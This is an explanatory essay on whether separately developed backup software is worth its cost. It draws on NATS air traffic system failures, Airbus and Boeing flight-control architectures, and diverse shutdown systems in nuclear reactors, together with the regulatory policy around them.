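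A second program would have had a better chance of preventing the failure here than on Ariane 5. The faulty module's specification covered any role, but its code allowed only for civil ones. A second team working from that specification could have got the limit right, and a server running its code would then have accepted the repeated command. But correcting the existing check took NATS only days, whereas removing Watching Mode would have taken several person-years.

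### August 2023: one flight plan stops both systems

NATS had a similar failure in a different system on 28 August 2023, a public holiday. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, traces it to the flight plan of an aircraft flying from Los Angeles to Paris.

The system had to work out where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had added extra waypoints to the airline's plan, and the system accepted an exit point only if the original plan also contained it. It rejected two candidates for this reason, then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there the code referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The system therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

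This impossible result caused an exception, and the primary system disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The secondary system then received the same plan and also disconnected itself, within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival at the primary. The plan remained at the front of the queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, it stopped again.

Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the system typically handled 800 in a busy hour. Automatic processing resumed after six hours, and NATS lifted the last flight restrictions three and a half hours later. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million.

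NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate waypoint codes and covered it in the requirements. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, found the solution harder to program than expected and missed part of the logic. A second team might have included the missing logic or found the problem just as difficult.

A test in June 2024 gave some direct evidence of what a different version would have done in this case. NATS ran the same flight plan through the original 2018 version of the software. That version also lacked the logic for duplicate codes, but it had a separate check that detected that the result made no sense. It would have passed the plan to staff for manual handling and continued with the next one. Frequentis Comsoft had substantially rewritten the software in 2021, and the new version did not include this check.

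Running the old version beside the new one, as Ashmore and colleagues suggest, could therefore have kept the service going, even though both versions had the same fault. However, the 2021 rewrite accommodated a change in how aircraft could use Scottish airspace, so the old version might not have handled all current flight plans.

### What different backups might have been worth

The three cases differ in how much a second program would have inherited:

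| | Ariane 5 | December 2014 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Unprotected conversion | Wrong limit in a check | Missing logic for duplicate codes |
| Did the specification cover the situation? | No, it omitted the trajectory | Yes | Yes |
| What a second program would probably have inherited | Alignment after lift-off, shutdown after any exception | Shutdown after an exception, repeated command | Shutdown after a critical exception, same flight plan |
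| Remedy without a second program | Stop alignment at lift-off | Correct the limit | Set the faulty plan aside |

In all three cases, an identical backup gave no protection against a design fault because it received the same or nearly the same input as the main unit. Ashmore and colleagues give further examples, including the failure of all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 in 2020. In another case, all the computers on a front-line military aircraft failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The pilot did not notice, and engineers discovered the problem only because a weapons test had required detailed recordings.

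The identical air traffic servers had handled hardware failures well. Walmsley and colleagues noted that the 2014 failure was the first to stop both servers since the system entered service in 2002, and they recommended keeping redundant hardware in the system's successor.

A list of failures cannot show whether a second, different program would have been worth its price. It leaves out the years in which that program would have cost money without preventing anything, and any failures it might have caused. If a failure like the flight-plan system's in 2023 happened once every ten years, preventing it would be worth roughly £7.5 million to £10 million a year. A second program that prevented half of such failures would be worth half as much. The ten-year interval is a guess, because the system had failed this way once in more than 15 million flight plans.

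NATS told the panel that the main obstacle to diverse software was the cost of developing it, integrating it and assuring its safety. It used diverse software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but knew of no air traffic service that used it for flight plans. It estimated that hiring about 200 people to enter plans by hand in the busiest seven months would cost £10.75 million a year and provide 80 percent of the automatic system's capacity. The panel agreed that manual backup on this scale was not justified.

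The panel thought the system should have been able to set aside a plan that would otherwise stop it. The supplier agreed that, in hindsight, the design should not have let the secondary system receive data that had already stopped the primary. Either change would probably have cost far less than a second program, but would have left the secondary system with the same undiscovered faults as the primary.

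The panel also recommended that NATS review its policy on diverse software and explain which systems use it. According to the CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025), NATS responded with a policy document and a review. The CAA accepted this recommendation as complete in December 2025 and did not mention any plan for a second flight-plan program.

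## Airbus and Boeing: dissimilar software against a single program

Airliner makers started using dissimilar software decades before NATS reviewed its policy on it. Traverse (1988), in *AIRBUS and ATR System Architecture and Specification*, counted 120 Airbus and 20 ATR 42 aircraft flying with it by mid-1986, in systems such as the autopilot and the flight instruments. Airbus then used it in its *fly-by-wire* aircraft, in which computers and wiring replace most of the cables and pulleys between the pilot and the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Boeing planned separately written programs for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, but switched to a single program during development.

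### Two types of computer on every Airbus

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988. Five computers move its elevators, which pitch the nose up or down; its ailerons, which roll the aircraft; and its spoilers, panels that rise from the top of the wing to reduce lift. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) describe two types of computer in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*. Thomson-CSF built the two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) around the 68010 processor. SFENA and Aerospatiale built the three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs) around the 80186. Different teams developed the two types from different functional specifications. Any one of the five computers can keep the aircraft flying safely.

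Each computer has a command channel and a monitor channel, with separate processors, memory and power supplies. The channels also run different software, so the A320 needs four programs where one could do the job. The difference between the channels guards against a programming mistake that moves a control surface to the wrong position, and the difference between the ELACs and the SECs guards against one that shuts down every computer.

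Later models kept the two types but called them primary and secondary computers. Traverse (2003) lists the last backup on each model, for use if every flight control computer stops:

| Aircraft | Main computers | Simpler computers | Last backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320 | 2 ELACs | 3 SECs | Mechanical links to the horizontal stabiliser and rudder |
| A340 | 3 primary | 2 secondary | The same, plus a backup system to damp yawing |
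| A340-600 | 3 primary | 2 secondary | Mechanical link to the stabiliser, separate electrical link from the pedals to the rudder |
| A380 | 3 primary | 3 secondary | Electrical backup for the rudder, elevators and ailerons |

The simpler computers leave out some functions on purpose. The main computers use measurements of the aircraft's motion to steady it, and they stop the pilot from stalling it or banking too steeply. According to Briere and colleagues, the simpler computers have only *direct laws*, which move each control surface in proportion to how far the pilot moves the stick. Programmers have fewer places to make mistakes when there is less code, but pilots lose the protections when the simpler computers take over.

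### From a disagreement to the last backup

Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, describe how control of the elevators passes from one computer to another on the A340-600. Combined with Briere and colleagues' account of the comparison between channels, the sequence is as follows:

1. Primary computer 1 controls both elevators. Its command channel calculates the order, and its monitor channel calculates its own and checks the actual position of the surface.
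2. If the difference exceeds a set threshold for long enough, the channel that detects it opens relays that disconnect the computer from the actuators. If the fault is in one actuator, the computer can switch off that actuator instead.
3. The disconnected computer also stops sending the signal that tells the others it is healthy. Primary computer 2, which is already running, takes over and uses different hydraulic circuits.
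4. If that computer fails too, secondary computer 1 takes over, followed if necessary by secondary computer 2.
5. If all four fail, the pilots control pitch through the mechanical link to the stabiliser while they try to reset the computers.

Airbus expects pilots to need the last backup extremely rarely, and Traverse notes that the company gets no credit for it in certification. This sequence has four computers, but three would meet the safety targets. Airbus added the fourth so that an airline could dispatch an aircraft with one broken.

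Control passes to another computer only when a computer detects its own failure. Suppose a design fault affects the primary computers on 100 occasions. On 80, the channels disagree and the computers shut down, but on the other 20, both channels calculate the same wrong order. The secondary computers can help only on the 80, so they cannot reduce dangerous failures by a factor of more than 5, however different their software is. On Qantas Flight 72, for example, nothing triggered a switch to the secondary computers when both channels of the primary computer in command made the same error.

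### How different the Airbus programs are

The software differs most between the two types of computer, because they start from different functional specifications. The two channels within each computer share a specification. On the A340, Airbus automatically generated part of the primary computers' code from the specification's diagrams, using one translator for the command channel and another for the monitor channel. An error in one translator would affect only one channel, but an error in the diagrams could affect both. Programmers wrote the secondary computers' software by hand. By the A380, Airbus was generating code for both types of computer, using different tools.

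The two channels also have essentially the same hardware design. A processor defect could therefore affect both, although their different programs might not trigger it at the same time. The A380's primary and secondary computers use different processors, the PowerPC and the Sharc.

Even the hardware has become harder to keep different. Traverse and colleagues report that as component suppliers became fewer, teams that chose their parts independently became more likely to choose some of the same ones. Airbus therefore replaced this "random" dissimilarity with a managed kind, in which the two teams agree to use different parts. This agreement resembles the deliberate links between teams that Salako and Strigini suggested.

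Writing several programs did not let Airbus spend less on each one, a saving some computer scientists had hoped for in the 1980s. Traverse and colleagues explain that the rules let a manufacturer reduce its development assurance if the system can tolerate design faults. Airbus still developed the system to the most demanding assurance level and added dissimilarity as a further precaution. Briere and colleagues acknowledge that dissimilarity has one-off development costs, but give no figure.

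### Nine lanes running one program

The Boeing 777 entered passenger service in June 1995. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, describes its three primary flight computers, which GEC-Avionics of London built. Each computer contains three computing "lanes", and all nine lanes calculate the same control laws.

Bartley calls the lanes identical. The lanes do the same job, but their hardware differs. Y. C. Yeh, a Boeing engineer, described three similar computers, each with three dissimilar lanes. The lanes use an Intel 80486, a Motorola 68040 and an AMD 29050 processor, and each processor has its own compiler to turn source code into machine instructions. All three compilers start from the same Ada source code.

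The system compares results at two levels. Within each computer, three lanes check each other's results, and one lane transmits them. If a lane produces a wrong output, the other two mark it as failed. Each computer then compares its command for an actuator with the other two computers' commands and uses the middle value. For example, if the three computers calculate elevator angles of 4.0, 4.1 and 12.0 degrees, all of them send 4.1.

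Each computer contains all three types of processor, so if a compiler error affects only the Intel lanes, each computer loses one lane and continues with two. If all the Intel lanes were in one computer, the same error would disable that whole computer. But all nine lanes run the same Ada source code, so a mistake in it could make them produce the same wrong command at the same time, and neither comparison would detect it.

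Airbus's and Boeing's designs are more alike than the terms "dissimilar software" and "single program" suggest. Where Airbus generates the code for both channels of a primary computer from one set of diagrams, it relies on different translators to make the code differ, much as Boeing relies on different compilers. The processors differ more between Boeing's lanes than between the two Airbus channels. The main advantage of the Airbus design is its second type of computer, which has its own specification.

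The 777 has a different kind of fallback, in four mainly analogue units called actuator control electronics. Normally they pass on the flight computers' commands. If all three flight computers fail, the units switch automatically to *direct mode* and take their commands from sensors on the pilots' controls. The pilots can also select direct mode with a switch, to bypass computers that all produce the same wrong command. Direct mode does not use the Ada program, so a mistake in the program cannot affect it. However, the four units are identical, so they could share a design fault, and every electrical command passes through them. If they all fail, the pilots still have cables to two spoiler panels and a mechanical control for the stabiliser.

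### Why Boeing gave up three separate programs

Boeing originally intended the 777's flight computers to have three programs, each written in a different language, as well as three processors. Hill (1997), who was the 777's chief engineer for embedded software, describes this plan in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"*. He writes that using three languages and using one both had recognised advantages and disadvantages, and that Boeing concluded after long study that one was better, but he does not list the reasons. He adds that the timing of the decision meant it actually raised costs in the short term.

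The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), written before the aircraft entered service, reports that Boeing had assigned three teams at GEC-Avionics to the work. The teams asked Boeing to clarify the specification so often that development slowed, and Boeing eventually chose to have one team write a single program. The newspaper attributes this to an unnamed source close to GEC-Avionics, and Boeing officials declined to be interviewed. Hill considers the reporter's coverage of Boeing biased and full of misinformation, but his own account agrees that Boeing planned separate programs and then dropped them. It is plausible that the teams' questions led to that decision, but the evidence is weak.

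If that account is right, the teams' questions threatened their independence as well as the schedule. Sending clarifications to all three teams would have made their programs more alike. If Boeing had answered only the team that asked, the programs could have disagreed because they were solving slightly different problems. Airbus partly avoided this difficulty by giving its secondary computers a smaller job and a separate specification. They take over from the primary computers instead of voting with them, so the commands from the two types of computer do not have to match closely.

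Boeing kept only the three processors and compilers from the original plan. The DO-178C warning about steps completed before versions separate, also quoted in NASA (2022), applies here to the requirements, the software design and the source code. Boeing relied on careful development and testing to find mistakes in them. It flew the new control laws on a modified 757 in 1992. It also built a laboratory that connected the aircraft's entire computer system to a full-sized working set of wing and tail controls, and aimed for 3,000 simulated flights there before the first real one.

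Boeing still had difficulty developing a single program. The final flight control software arrived in April 1995, 11 months late, according to the Seattle Times. At one point, running all three flight computers together crashed the data network that connected them. Mike DeWalt, the FAA's software expert, told the newspaper that he could confirm that developers had followed the agency's procedures but could not say that the software was safe.

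Flight tests found at least one mistake that separate teams would probably have shared. The flight computers compared the rudder's reported position with the position they had ordered, and shut down all rudder control if the two differed too much. On several early flights the tail flexed more than the programmers had expected, so the reported position was about 2 degrees too far and the computers shut down a working rudder. GEC-Avionics corrected the fault by allowing a larger difference. Three teams given the original limit would probably all have written programs that shut the rudder down.

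### What each design protects against

The table compares the main Airbus arrangement with the 777. It describes what the designs should do, because neither company has published failure rates for its separate programs.

| | Airbus, with two types of computer | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| One computer breaks down | Another takes over | The other two continue |
| Fault in one processor design | May affect both channels of one type, but the other type uses a different processor | One lane in each computer fails and the other two outvote it |
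| Fault in one compiler or code translator | The channels should disagree if the fault affects only one of them | One lane in each computer fails and the other two outvote it |
| Coding mistake | May make the channels disagree, so that another computer takes over | Affects all nine lanes, so voting may not detect it |
| Wrong rule in the specification | Can affect both channels, but perhaps not the other type | Affects all nine lanes |
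| All main computers shut down | Simpler computers take over | Mainly analogue units connect the pilots' controls to the actuators |
| Wrong sensor data that looks plausible | Remains | Remains |
| Development | Two functional specifications, two computer designs and four programs | One program, compiled and tested for three processors |
| Later changes | May have to be made to several programs, which can differ in what they need | One change to the source code, compiled and tested three times, but any mistake reaches every lane |

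Airbus spends more on protection against coding mistakes. Boeing is well protected against faults in processors and compilers, and if its program fails completely, the analogue units provide a fallback that has little in common with it. Boeing is most exposed when the program keeps running but sends the same wrong command in every lane, because the direct link then helps only if the pilots notice and use the switch. Airbus has some protection against a coding mistake of this kind, but much less against a wrong command that comes from a specification both channels share.

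The cost of the additional Airbus programs is hard to estimate. Four programs need not cost four times as much as one, because the secondary computers do less and tools generate much of the code. A single program also costs more when it has to run on three processors instead of one. Suppliers had to produce Ada compilers for quite different chips, and a 777 supplier told the Seattle Times that early compilers produced 20 machine steps for a statement that should have needed about three.

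### How the two designs performed in service

Traverse and colleagues give two examples of dissimilar computers helping an Airbus in flight. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and both ELACs stopped working as the temperature rose. One batch of ELACs contained a component whose temperature range did not quite match its specification. On an A340, a very unusual failure of a single component trapped the logic of all three primary computers until a reset restored them. In each case the aircraft still had computers of the other type.

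Both cases support having two types of computer, but neither involved a programming mistake, so they don't show how much Airbus gained by writing four programs. If the SECs had run the ELACs' software on their own hardware, they would probably have survived the heat just as well.

A better test of the software came on 14 June 2020, when all three primary computers on a China Airlines A330 shut down almost simultaneously as the aircraft landed at Taipei Songshan Airport. The Taiwan Transportation Safety Board traced the shutdown to the comparison between the command and monitor channels in each computer. The channels are not synchronised, and they were unusually far out of step just then. The pilot was also moving the rudder pedals as the computers switched from their flight rules to their ground rules. The channels therefore calculated rudder orders that differed by more than the threshold,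 and primary computer 1 shut down. The other two took over in turn and shut down for the same reason.

The secondary computers kept working, so the pilots still had electrical control of the aircraft. But the aircraft lost its thrust reversers, automatic brakes and automatic spoiler deployment, which all depended on a primary computer. The secondary computers were too simple to provide these functions, though their simplicity also makes them less likely to fail. The pilots braked as hard as they could with the pedals and stopped about 10 metres before the end of the runway.

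The different software in the two channels did not protect the primary computers, because the comparison between the channels shut them down. Identical programs might also have disagreed if they had read the pedals at different moments. As in the 777's rudder problem, a check designed to catch faulty equipment disabled working equipment.

The A320 had a more widespread problem in 2025. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots, injuring several people, and diverted to Tampa. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by the flight controls. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected ELACs before further passenger flights. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only an earlier version of the ELAC software, which airlines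 could reinstall in a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware.

Radiation normally corrupts one computer at a time, and redundancy usually handles such random faults well. However, every ELAC with the affected software version had the same vulnerability. The SECs were not recalled, but a second type of computer helps only if the first stops sending commands. According to the agency's directive, a faulty ELAC could in the worst case move the elevators enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The directive did not explain how corrupted data could get past the comparison between the channels.

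The most comparable 777 event occurred near Perth on 1 August 2005, when a Malaysia Airlines flight to Kuala Lumpur pitched up while climbing through about 38,000 feet on autopilot. The aircraft rose to about 41,000 feet and slowed to 158 knots, which set off the stall warning, before the pilots regained control and returned to Perth. Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, quote the ATSB's finding that the accelerometer whose readings the software wrongly accepted was already known to be faulty.

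An accelerometer in the air data unit had failed in 2001, but the unit had enough spare sensors to work without it, so the airline could keep flying the aircraft. When a second accelerometer failed in 2005, the unit's software began using the old faulty one again. The FAA ordered airlines to return to an earlier version of the software.

Separate programs for the flight computers would probably have made little difference, because the false data came from another unit. A separately written program in that unit might have kept ignoring the faulty accelerometer, but Boeing's decision about the flight computers did not concern the unit's software.

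### Why safety records cannot settle the question

None of these events was a clear case of an ordinary coding mistake in the flight computers, the kind of fault that separate programming teams are most likely to prevent. Comparing the aircraft's accident rates does not solve this problem, because serious failures of flight control computers are too rare.

Suppose each design has flown for 100 million hours. One has a catastrophic flight-computer failure on average once in a billion hours, and the other has them three times as often. The expected numbers of failures are 0.1 and 0.3. The chance that neither fleet has had one is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. There is a 23 percent chance that only the worse design has had a failure, and a 7 percent chance that only the better one has. Most of the time the two records would look equally good, and if there had been a single accident, it could easily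 have happened to the better design.

A clean record is also weak evidence that either design meets its target. After 100 million hours without a failure, an engineer could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate was below about 3 per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target of one per billion hours. Traverse and colleagues cite more than 40 million flight hours on fly-by-wire Airbus aircraft as satisfactory experience. That record is good evidence against frequent failures, but it cannot show how much of the safety came from the extra programs.

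The aircraft also differ in many other ways, any of which might be the reason if one had fewer accidents. The A320 makes shorter flights than the 777, so it takes off and lands more often per hour in service. Their sensors and maintenance also differ. The normal Airbus control laws prevent a pilot from exceeding certain limits, whereas the 777 resists but lets the pilot exceed them by applying more force.

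Incidents are more common than accidents, but they are not a fair sample either. When an Airbus computer disconnects itself and another takes over smoothly, the event may never appear in a public report. A coding mistake that Boeing's tests removed before delivery doesn't appear in the service record, although preventing such mistakes was one aim of the work Boeing did instead of writing two more programs.

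Regulators therefore have to judge the designs themselves. For years they disagreed about whether careful development was enough or whether a critical system also had to tolerate any remaining mistakes. Specialists from the Brazilian, Canadian, European and US aviation authorities met between 2022 and 2025 to agree on a common approach, mostly because of difficult cases involving fly-by-wire controls. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* states that critical systems need both careful development and tolerance of remaining mistakes.

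This does not oblige every manufacturer to write several programs. The team accepts different architecture and monitoring as ways to contain a mistake, and recognises that complete protection may be impractical. It asks manufacturers to look systematically for any single development mistake that could cause a catastrophe, add protection where feasible, and justify any remaining exposure. The team calls this analysis "inherently subjective and guided by experienced judgment", and does not allow manufacturers to assign numerical probabilities to such mistakes in it.

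Under this approach, a manufacturer proposing a system like the 777's could point to the analogue units as protection against losing its single program, but it would still have to explain what would happen if all nine lanes gave the same wrong command. A manufacturer using the Airbus arrangement would have to answer a similar question about any rule both channels share.

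## Diverse shutdown systems in nuclear reactors

A reactor's protection system mostly needs to give one command, to *trip* the reactor (stop the chain reaction quickly), whereas a flight computer has to keep producing correct commands until the aircraft lands. The fuel in a tripped reactor still produces heat and needs cooling, but the reactor is far safer than one running with a serious fault, so tripping provides the safe state that Bishop's fail-safe pair requires.

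Popov and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in nuclear protection, in which two systems each read their own plant data and either can shut the reactor down on its own. There is no voter between them that could fail, and their calculations do not have to match. The pair fails only if neither system orders a shutdown when the reactor needs one.

Engineers rate shutdown systems by their *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a system fails to act when plant conditions require it. The probability that both systems in a pair fail is the probability that system A fails multiplied by the probability that system B fails on a demand on which A fails. As with separately written programs, B may fail far more often on those demands than on others.

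### Darlington's two computers

The Darlington station near Toronto has four CANDU reactors, a Canadian design in which heavy water acts as the moderator, slowing the neutrons to sustain the chain reaction. Its two shutdown systems were the first nuclear safety systems in Canada to run on software, according to Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) developed both for the station's operator, Ontario Hydro. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, give the main differences:

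| | Shutdown system 1 (SDS1) | Shutdown system 2 (SDS2) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical action | Drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core | Injects gadolinium nitrate, a neutron absorber, into the moderator through eight nozzles |
| Computers | General Automation | DEC |
| Main program | 7,000 lines of FORTRAN | 13,000 lines of Pascal |
| Operating software | None | A small kernel written for the purpose |
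| Vote among its three channels | Relays outside the computers | Software |

(The two systems also share out about 6,000 lines of assembler, a low-level language.)

The voting rules also differ. SDS1 shuts down the reactor if any two of its channels trip, even on different measurements. SDS2 requires two channels to trip on the same measurement. If a faulty pressure sensor trips one channel and a faulty flow sensor trips another, SDS1 will shut down a healthy reactor and SDS2 will not.

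SDS1 and SDS2 protect against the same list of accidents, and within each system, two different kinds of measurement must be able to detect every accident on the list. This functional diversity lies mostly within each system, because both systems measure similar quantities, such as neutron levels, pressures and flow, although they use separate sensors and cables. If the designers misjudged how an accident would affect those quantities, both systems could miss it, and having two physical ways to stop the reactor would not help.

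Ontario Hydro required each shutdown system to be unavailable for less than a thousandth of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year. This kind of target suits equipment that breaks and gets repaired, whereas a programming mistake is present all year but affects the system only on certain demands. In Kelly's *Parnas Tables*, a retired engineer from the Ontario utility says one of the project's underlying problems was that nobody could quantify the software's reliability.

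The systems do not operate completely separately either. For certain measurements, a circuit blocks SDS2 once SDS1 has reduced the power. This presumably spares the operators from cleaning the gadolinium out of the moderator before restarting. It also creates a new way for the pair to fail, because the circuit could wrongly register that SDS1 had succeeded and block SDS2.

### Checking two programs

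In 1982, Canada's regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no objection in principle to computerised shutdown. By 1987 it was warning that the software might delay Darlington's licence, and it hired the computer scientist David Parnas to advise it. Parnas found the software and its documents too poorly organised to review properly, and recommended a redesign. Ontario Hydro and AECL refused, arguing that their code had a good history and that rewriting it could introduce new dangers.

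The two sides settled in 1989 on a mathematical inspection of the existing code:

1. One team rewrote the requirements as tables that stated exactly what the software should do under each condition.
2. A second team worked backwards from the code, producing tables of what each routine actually did.
3. A third team compared the two sets of tables by hand and investigated every difference.
4. The companies then took the regulator's representatives through the results.

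This work was slow. In an example Kelly gives, one routine with 34 executable lines needed about 21 pages of tables. Wassyng was hired for six weeks but stayed for nearly ten months.

The people involved disagreed about what the inspection achieved. Parnas said it had found a major error, caused by ambiguous documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro and AECL thought the software was already good enough and that they needed the inspection only to get the licence. Kelly concluded that the money bought "no increase in safety". That is hard to reconcile with Parnas's account, although Craigen and colleagues do not say what the error would have done in an accident. Ontario Hydro also hired Nancy Leveson, of the Knight–Leveson experiment, to review the code. An analysis of how the software could contribute to an accident found no error that would create a hazard, but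 led to 42 changes.

Cost estimates vary widely. Craigen and colleagues put the computer systems at about C$16 million including hardware, a quarter of it for verification, and the inspection at 35 person-years. Kelly puts verification at $18 million and later at more than $30 million. The $18 million figure comes from 60 × 60 × 52 × 100, apparently 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. At the same hours and hourly rate, 35 person-years would cost about $11 million, so the C$4 million for verification implied by Craigen and colleagues looks low and Kelly's figures look high.

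The delay cost Ontario Hydro more than the inspection did, and far more than the C$1 million it had originally expected to save by using computers. Craigen and colleagues report that the shutdown software held up the licence by at least two to three months, and perhaps by as much as a year, while interest cost C$20 million a month. The total was therefore between C$40 million and C$240 million. Some of the higher figure may not be due to the software, since Parnas pointed out that vibration and bearing problems were also delaying the station.

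Diversity accounted for only part of this. A single program would have faced the same doubts but needed only one inspection. The regulator allowed Darlington to run at 1 percent of full power in November 1989, after the inspection of SDS1, and at full power in February 1990, after the inspection of SDS2. Each program had to be checked even though there was a second, different one. However, the complete shutdown systems cost on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars, so the programs were a small part of the cost of having two systems.

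The regulator also considered the software unsuitable for the long term. The licence allowed no changes to it and required a redesign, because any change might have meant repeating the whole verification. For the new versions, Ontario Hydro and AECL wrote detailed procedures for every stage of the work, many of which needed separate versions for SDS1 and SDS2 because the two systems differed. The new designs confined each likely change to one part of the program. The regulator could then check a sample of the finished work that the developers could not predict. Wassyng and colleagues consider this method far more effective than the original inspection.

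### Sizewell B's simpler backup

Britain's Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, has a computer in only one of its two protection systems. In June 1989, a minister told Parliament that the computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, while a secondary system without computers would cover the "less unlikely" ones, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of debates. Westinghouse supplied the primary system's software. The secondary system used established British technology, according to Hansard (1991). Each system has four channels and acts when two of them agree.

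A shutdown system with no software cannot contain the same coding mistake as a computer-based system or depend on the same compiler, but both can still be built to the same wrong requirement.

The second system is simpler if it covers only the more frequent faults, and this can be enough because one system may be reliable enough for the rarer ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that the designers will accept one unprotected fault in a million years. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 years, a single system that fails on one demand in 1,000 meets the target. For a fault that occurs every year, shutdown must fail on no more than one demand in a million, which no single system is likely to achieve. Two systems that each fail on one demand in 1,000 would achieve it if they failed independently. But if the second failed on a tenth of the demands on which the first failed, an unprotected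 fault would occur every 10,000 years on average, a hundred times too often.

A regulator has reason to be cautious about a claimed failure probability of one in 1,000 for each shutdown system and one in a million for the pair. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that supporting a probability of one in 10,000 takes 46,000 test demands without a failure. By the same calculation, one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands and one in a million takes 4.6 million. Testers can manage 4,600 demands but not 4.6 million, so the claim for the pair would have to rest on an argument that the systems are different enough, and nobody has a reliable way to turn such an argument into a probability.

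The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the British regulator, therefore asked for other evidence about the software. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, it wanted a "robust demonstration of excellence of production", an independent assessment of the design, and thorough testing from prototype to finished product. The inspectorate would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, use the primary system's software until it had accepted the safety case. It also assessed the secondary system, and would not let Nuclear Electric load fuel until it had finished that assessment.

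British regulators still work this way. The key principle for software in *Computer Based Safety Systems*, guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), is that the more reliability a plant needs from its software, the more demanding the development standards must be. When ONR assessed a later reactor design, it reported significant shortfalls in the evidence of how well the main computer platform had been produced, and the designer had to plan work to correct them. ONR also judged that a hardware-based secondary system provided adequate diversity.

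Protection systems without software may become harder to buy. Popov and colleagues observed in 1999 that alternatives without software were practically disappearing for many functions, even for simple sensors. Littlewood and Strigini wrote their advice on diversity for British nuclear companies because both protection systems might have to use software, as at Darlington.

### American rules on common failures

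The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the same problem in 1993. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, describes the policy it adopted for digital systems, which had four points:

1. The applicant had to assess whether the plant had enough layers of defence and enough diversity.
2. The assessment had to combine each possible common failure with each event in the plant's accident analysis.
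3. If a common failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing that function or a different one that would serve.
4. The control room needed displays and manual controls that were independent of the digital system.

The policy made some allowance for cost. The diverse means did not have to meet the full standard for safety equipment. Applicants could also use realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones, because the NRC considered common-mode digital failures too unlikely to include among the events a plant must be designed for.

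A later report for the NRC, NUREG/CR-7007 (2010), sorts differences between two systems into seven categories: design, equipment manufacturer, processing equipment, function, life cycle, signal and logic. Darlington's two systems differ clearly in manufacturer, processing equipment, logic and function, since one drops rods and the other injects an absorber. They differ less in signal, because they measure similar quantities. They also differ less in life cycle, which covers people and methods, because AECL developed both. Sizewell B's two systems differ most in design, because only one uses a computer.

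NUREG/CR-7007 also offers a method for scoring how diverse two systems are. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the current guidance for its reviewers, warns that this method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the only justification for a design. A high score indicates that two systems differ in many ways, but it doesn't measure how often they would fail together.

The industry wanted the policy changed. In *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, Campbell (2022) argued that the extra equipment, engineering and maintenance required for diverse systems discouraged plants from replacing obsolete controls with more reliable digital ones. The paper gives no cost figures, so readers cannot compare the expense with the benefit. Even under the policy, the NRC approved a digital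 upgrade of the core protection calculators at Waterford 3 in Louisiana in August 2021.

Campbell's technical objection is stronger. Research on events at nuclear plants had found that mistakes in system requirements were the leading contributing factor, and a backup built to the same requirements would contain the same mistakes. But this is a reason to prefer functional diversity, which the policy allowed, rather than to give up diversity.

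Campbell also wanted the NRC to accept modern hazard analysis, in which engineers search systematically for ways a design could behave unsafely. Researchers had given engineering teams digital designs with known defects, without disclosing the defects, and the teams found them. Campbell reports that traditional work on diversity had not dealt with these defects effectively. The result supports using hazard analysis, but the paper does not give the number of designs or defects. Finding defects that researchers already know about is also weak evidence that the method will find all defects.

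The NRC's first reason for keeping diversity is that digital systems are complex. Apart from a few simple designs, nobody can test them fully or know all the ways they might fail. Digital upgrades can also connect functions that used to have separate equipment, or make them share networks and power supplies, so a single fault may affect several layers of defence.

*Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) gives the text of the revised policy that the Commission approved on 25 May 2023. An applicant can now rely on measures other than diversity if it shows that they adequately prevent or limit a common failure. Alternatively, it can show that the failure would add little to the plant's risk. If it can do neither, it must still provide a diverse means.

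In the 2022 proposal, Dorman explained how an applicant might show that a common failure adds little risk. The applicant assigns the failure a pessimistic probability and calculates how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. Suppose an event happens once in 10,000 years and the plant's other defences fail to handle it one time in 100. Even if the digital system always failed, its failure would add at most one case of core damage from that event in a million years.

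The NRC lets applicants calculate the consequences of a common failure, but they cannot use a calculated probability to argue that careful design has made the failure rare enough. Dorman wrote that there was not enough experience to have confidence in such numbers, so staff would not approve them for the most important systems.

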